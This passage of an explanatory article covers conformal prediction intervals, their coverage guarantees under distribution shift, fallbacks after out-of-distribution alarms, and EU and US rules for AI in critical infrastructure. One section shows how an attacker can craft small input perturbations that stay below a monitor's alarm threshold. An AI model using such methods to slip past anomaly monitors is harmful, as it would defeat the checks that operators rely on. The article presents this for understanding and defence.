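With $n$ past errors and an accepted miss rate $\alpha$, the method takes the $k$-th smallest error, where

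$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a miss rate of 20%, $k$ is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth smallest error is 40 MW. If the next forecast is 1,000 MW, the interval runs from 960 to 1,040 MW.

If nothing has changed, the next error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking by size with the other nine. In eight of those places it is no larger than 40 MW, so the interval contains the actual demand with a probability of at least 80%. This holds even for a bad model, which just gets a wide interval. But the ten errors must be exchangeable, which means that every order is equally likely. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* notes that the standard method therefore has to be adapted for time series.

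A cold snap could break this condition. If errors triple, only two of the nine errors, now 30 and 36 MW, are still within 40 MW, and coverage falls from 80% to about 22%.

Coverage can be poor in dangerous hours even without a shift, because the 80% is an average over all hours. Intervals that contain actual demand in 35% of the coldest tenth of hours and 85% of the other hours still reach 80% overall.

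### What adaptive intervals promise

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) corrects the interval after every outcome. It replaces the fixed miss rate in the calculation with a changing one:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.20 to 0.16. The formula for $k$ then picks the ninth error instead of the eighth, so the band widens from ±40 to ±70 MW. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01, so four successes cancel one miss.

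Adding up the corrections over $T$ forecasts gives

$$\text{share of misses} - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The changing rate stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, because the interval becomes infinitely wide when the rate falls below 0 and empty when it rises above 1. In the example, the share of misses therefore differs from 20% by at most $17/T$. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the intervals will miss between 1,735 and 1,769 times, whatever happens to demand.

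This guarantee doesn't specify which hours the intervals will miss, and the misses may fall on the night of a winter storm. If the list of past errors stays the same, three misses in a row make the next interval infinitely wide, because the formula then requires the tenth smallest of nine errors, which doesn't exist. An infinite interval always contains the actual demand, but it doesn't help an operator decide how many power plants to start. A useless method that gave an infinite interval four hours out of five and an empty one in the fifth would also meet the 80% target.

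Later versions reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that also keeps coverage close to the target over shorter periods. The method in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises earlier predictions as new data arrive, but it still guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes methods whose corrections shrink over time. Their intervals settle at the right width if conditions stay the same, but the smaller corrections make them slower to react to a late change.

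A guarantee that holds only on average over time is even weaker for a machine than for a forecast. A forecaster can make up for a bad night with many good ones, but a drone destroyed in a crash has no later flights to offset it. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) claims "asymptotic long-run safety" for a controller that uses its model's errors over the last few steps to set the safety margin for the next few.

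### What can happen after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if enough time remains for the response to work. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m away and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs $20^2/(2 \times 6) \approx 33$ m to stop. The remaining 17 m leave 0.8 seconds for the monitor and the brakes to react. At 25 m/s the car needs 52 m, so it can't stop in time even if the alarm is immediate.

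Switching to a simpler controller is often the fastest response. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2025) combines this with an alarm based on disagreement between models. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. In the paper's main example, several networks predict where a pedestrian will walk, and a simulated car plans around their average prediction. If the networks disagree too much, the car instead avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed.

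The researchers used conformal prediction to set the alarm's threshold. This limits the rate of false alarms in familiar conditions but doesn't guarantee that the alarm will sound in unfamiliar ones. If all the networks wrongly predict that the pedestrian will stop, they agree, so the car keeps following the ordinary plan. The fallback depends on the assumed top speed, and it may leave the car unable to move through a crowd.

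A fallback can create new dangers. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that lands on a busy road because its camera system has been flagged as unreliable. Engineers therefore have to test the normal controller and the fallback together. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this by calibrating on complete runs in which the controller switches between its normal and safe modes. The resulting guarantee applies only to new runs from the same distribution.

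Widening the safety margin is less disruptive than a switch. The planner in *Safety Beyond the Training Data* keeps the robot further from obstacles where the estimated error is larger. This requires a usable estimate of the error's size, which an alarm that only flags "unfamiliar" doesn't provide. It also requires free space. If the margin grows to 60 cm in a corridor that leaves 50 cm on either side of the robot, no safe plan exists.

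People can take over when there are minutes or hours to decide, as PJM's forecasters did, though more information doesn't always lead them to the right conclusion. They also need alarms they can trust. If a model fails in one hour in a thousand, and a monitor catches 90% of these failures but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary hours, then in 10,000 hours it gives nine real warnings and about 100 false ones. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. It adds that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment without it.

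A forecasting model can also decline to give a forecast. In *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting Under Future Uncertainty*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) rejected about 10% of inputs as too unusual or uncertain. On one set of electrical transformer data, this cut the average error of the remaining 96-step forecasts by 15%. For exchange rates the reduction was less than 2%, which suggests that bad forecasts were hard to predict from the inputs. A grid operator still needs a forecast for the rejected hours, which may be the ones that matter most.

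Retraining is the slowest response, because it has to wait for outcomes from the new conditions. It makes sense for a lockdown that lasts weeks or an actuator that wears out over months, but it is too slow for the robot arm, where the box falls less than a second after the last chance to stop.

### Why an attack can get past a monitor

A monitor that flags large or improbable changes in the input can miss an attack, because an attacker seeks a small change with a large effect. Suppose a household forecast has 98 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.02, and an ordinary new window lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest training window. An attacker who moves every input by 0.05 in the harmful direction shifts the forecast by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This perturbation has a length of $0.05 \times \sqrt{98} \approx 0.5$. If it is perpendicular to the line between the two windows, the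 distance grows only to $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2} \approx 1.12$. If the distance for ordinary windows varies by more than this increase, a distance check raises no alarm.

An attacker who knows the monitor can do better. If $s$ is the monitor's score and $\tau$ is the level at which it raises an alarm, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

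Anand and Pappas evaded their autoencoder alarm in essentially this way. Checking whether models disagree is not a reliable defence either, because a perturbation computed for one network often misleads others in the same way. A check that compares whole batches is even easier to evade, because one false reading among 70 barely changes their distribution.

Detecting a falsified reading requires information that the attacker doesn't control. Comparing the reading with one from a second meter on another network can expose it, even if it looks ordinary.

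### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that automatically disconnects customers to protect the grid would probably qualify, but a demand forecast that only helps an operator buy power might not.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust throughout their lifetime, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. Providers must also take suitable measures against adversarial examples. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt the system. The Act sets no detection rate, false-alarm rate or maximum delay.

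These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

Aviation has separate rules, which suit learned models poorly. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reports that the main standard for aircraft software requires engineers to test all the conditions that contribute to a decision in the code. Such a test reveals little about a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes from its training data rather than written rules. At the time of the review, there was no standard for certifying machine learning.

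The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since developed guidance for systems that assist pilots or work alongside them. It asks applicants to define a model's operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is meant to work. The system should then monitor whether its inputs stay inside that domain, in both range and distribution, and tell the user if they don't. This monitoring covers unfamiliar inputs but not a change in how ordinary inputs relate to their outcomes.

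In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance for industrial control systems, such as those used in dams, water treatment plants and traffic control. The agencies warn that models can become less accurate when they meet data absent from their training or when a plant changes its production process. They advise operators to monitor for this and to build in fail-safe mechanisms, but following the guidance is voluntary.
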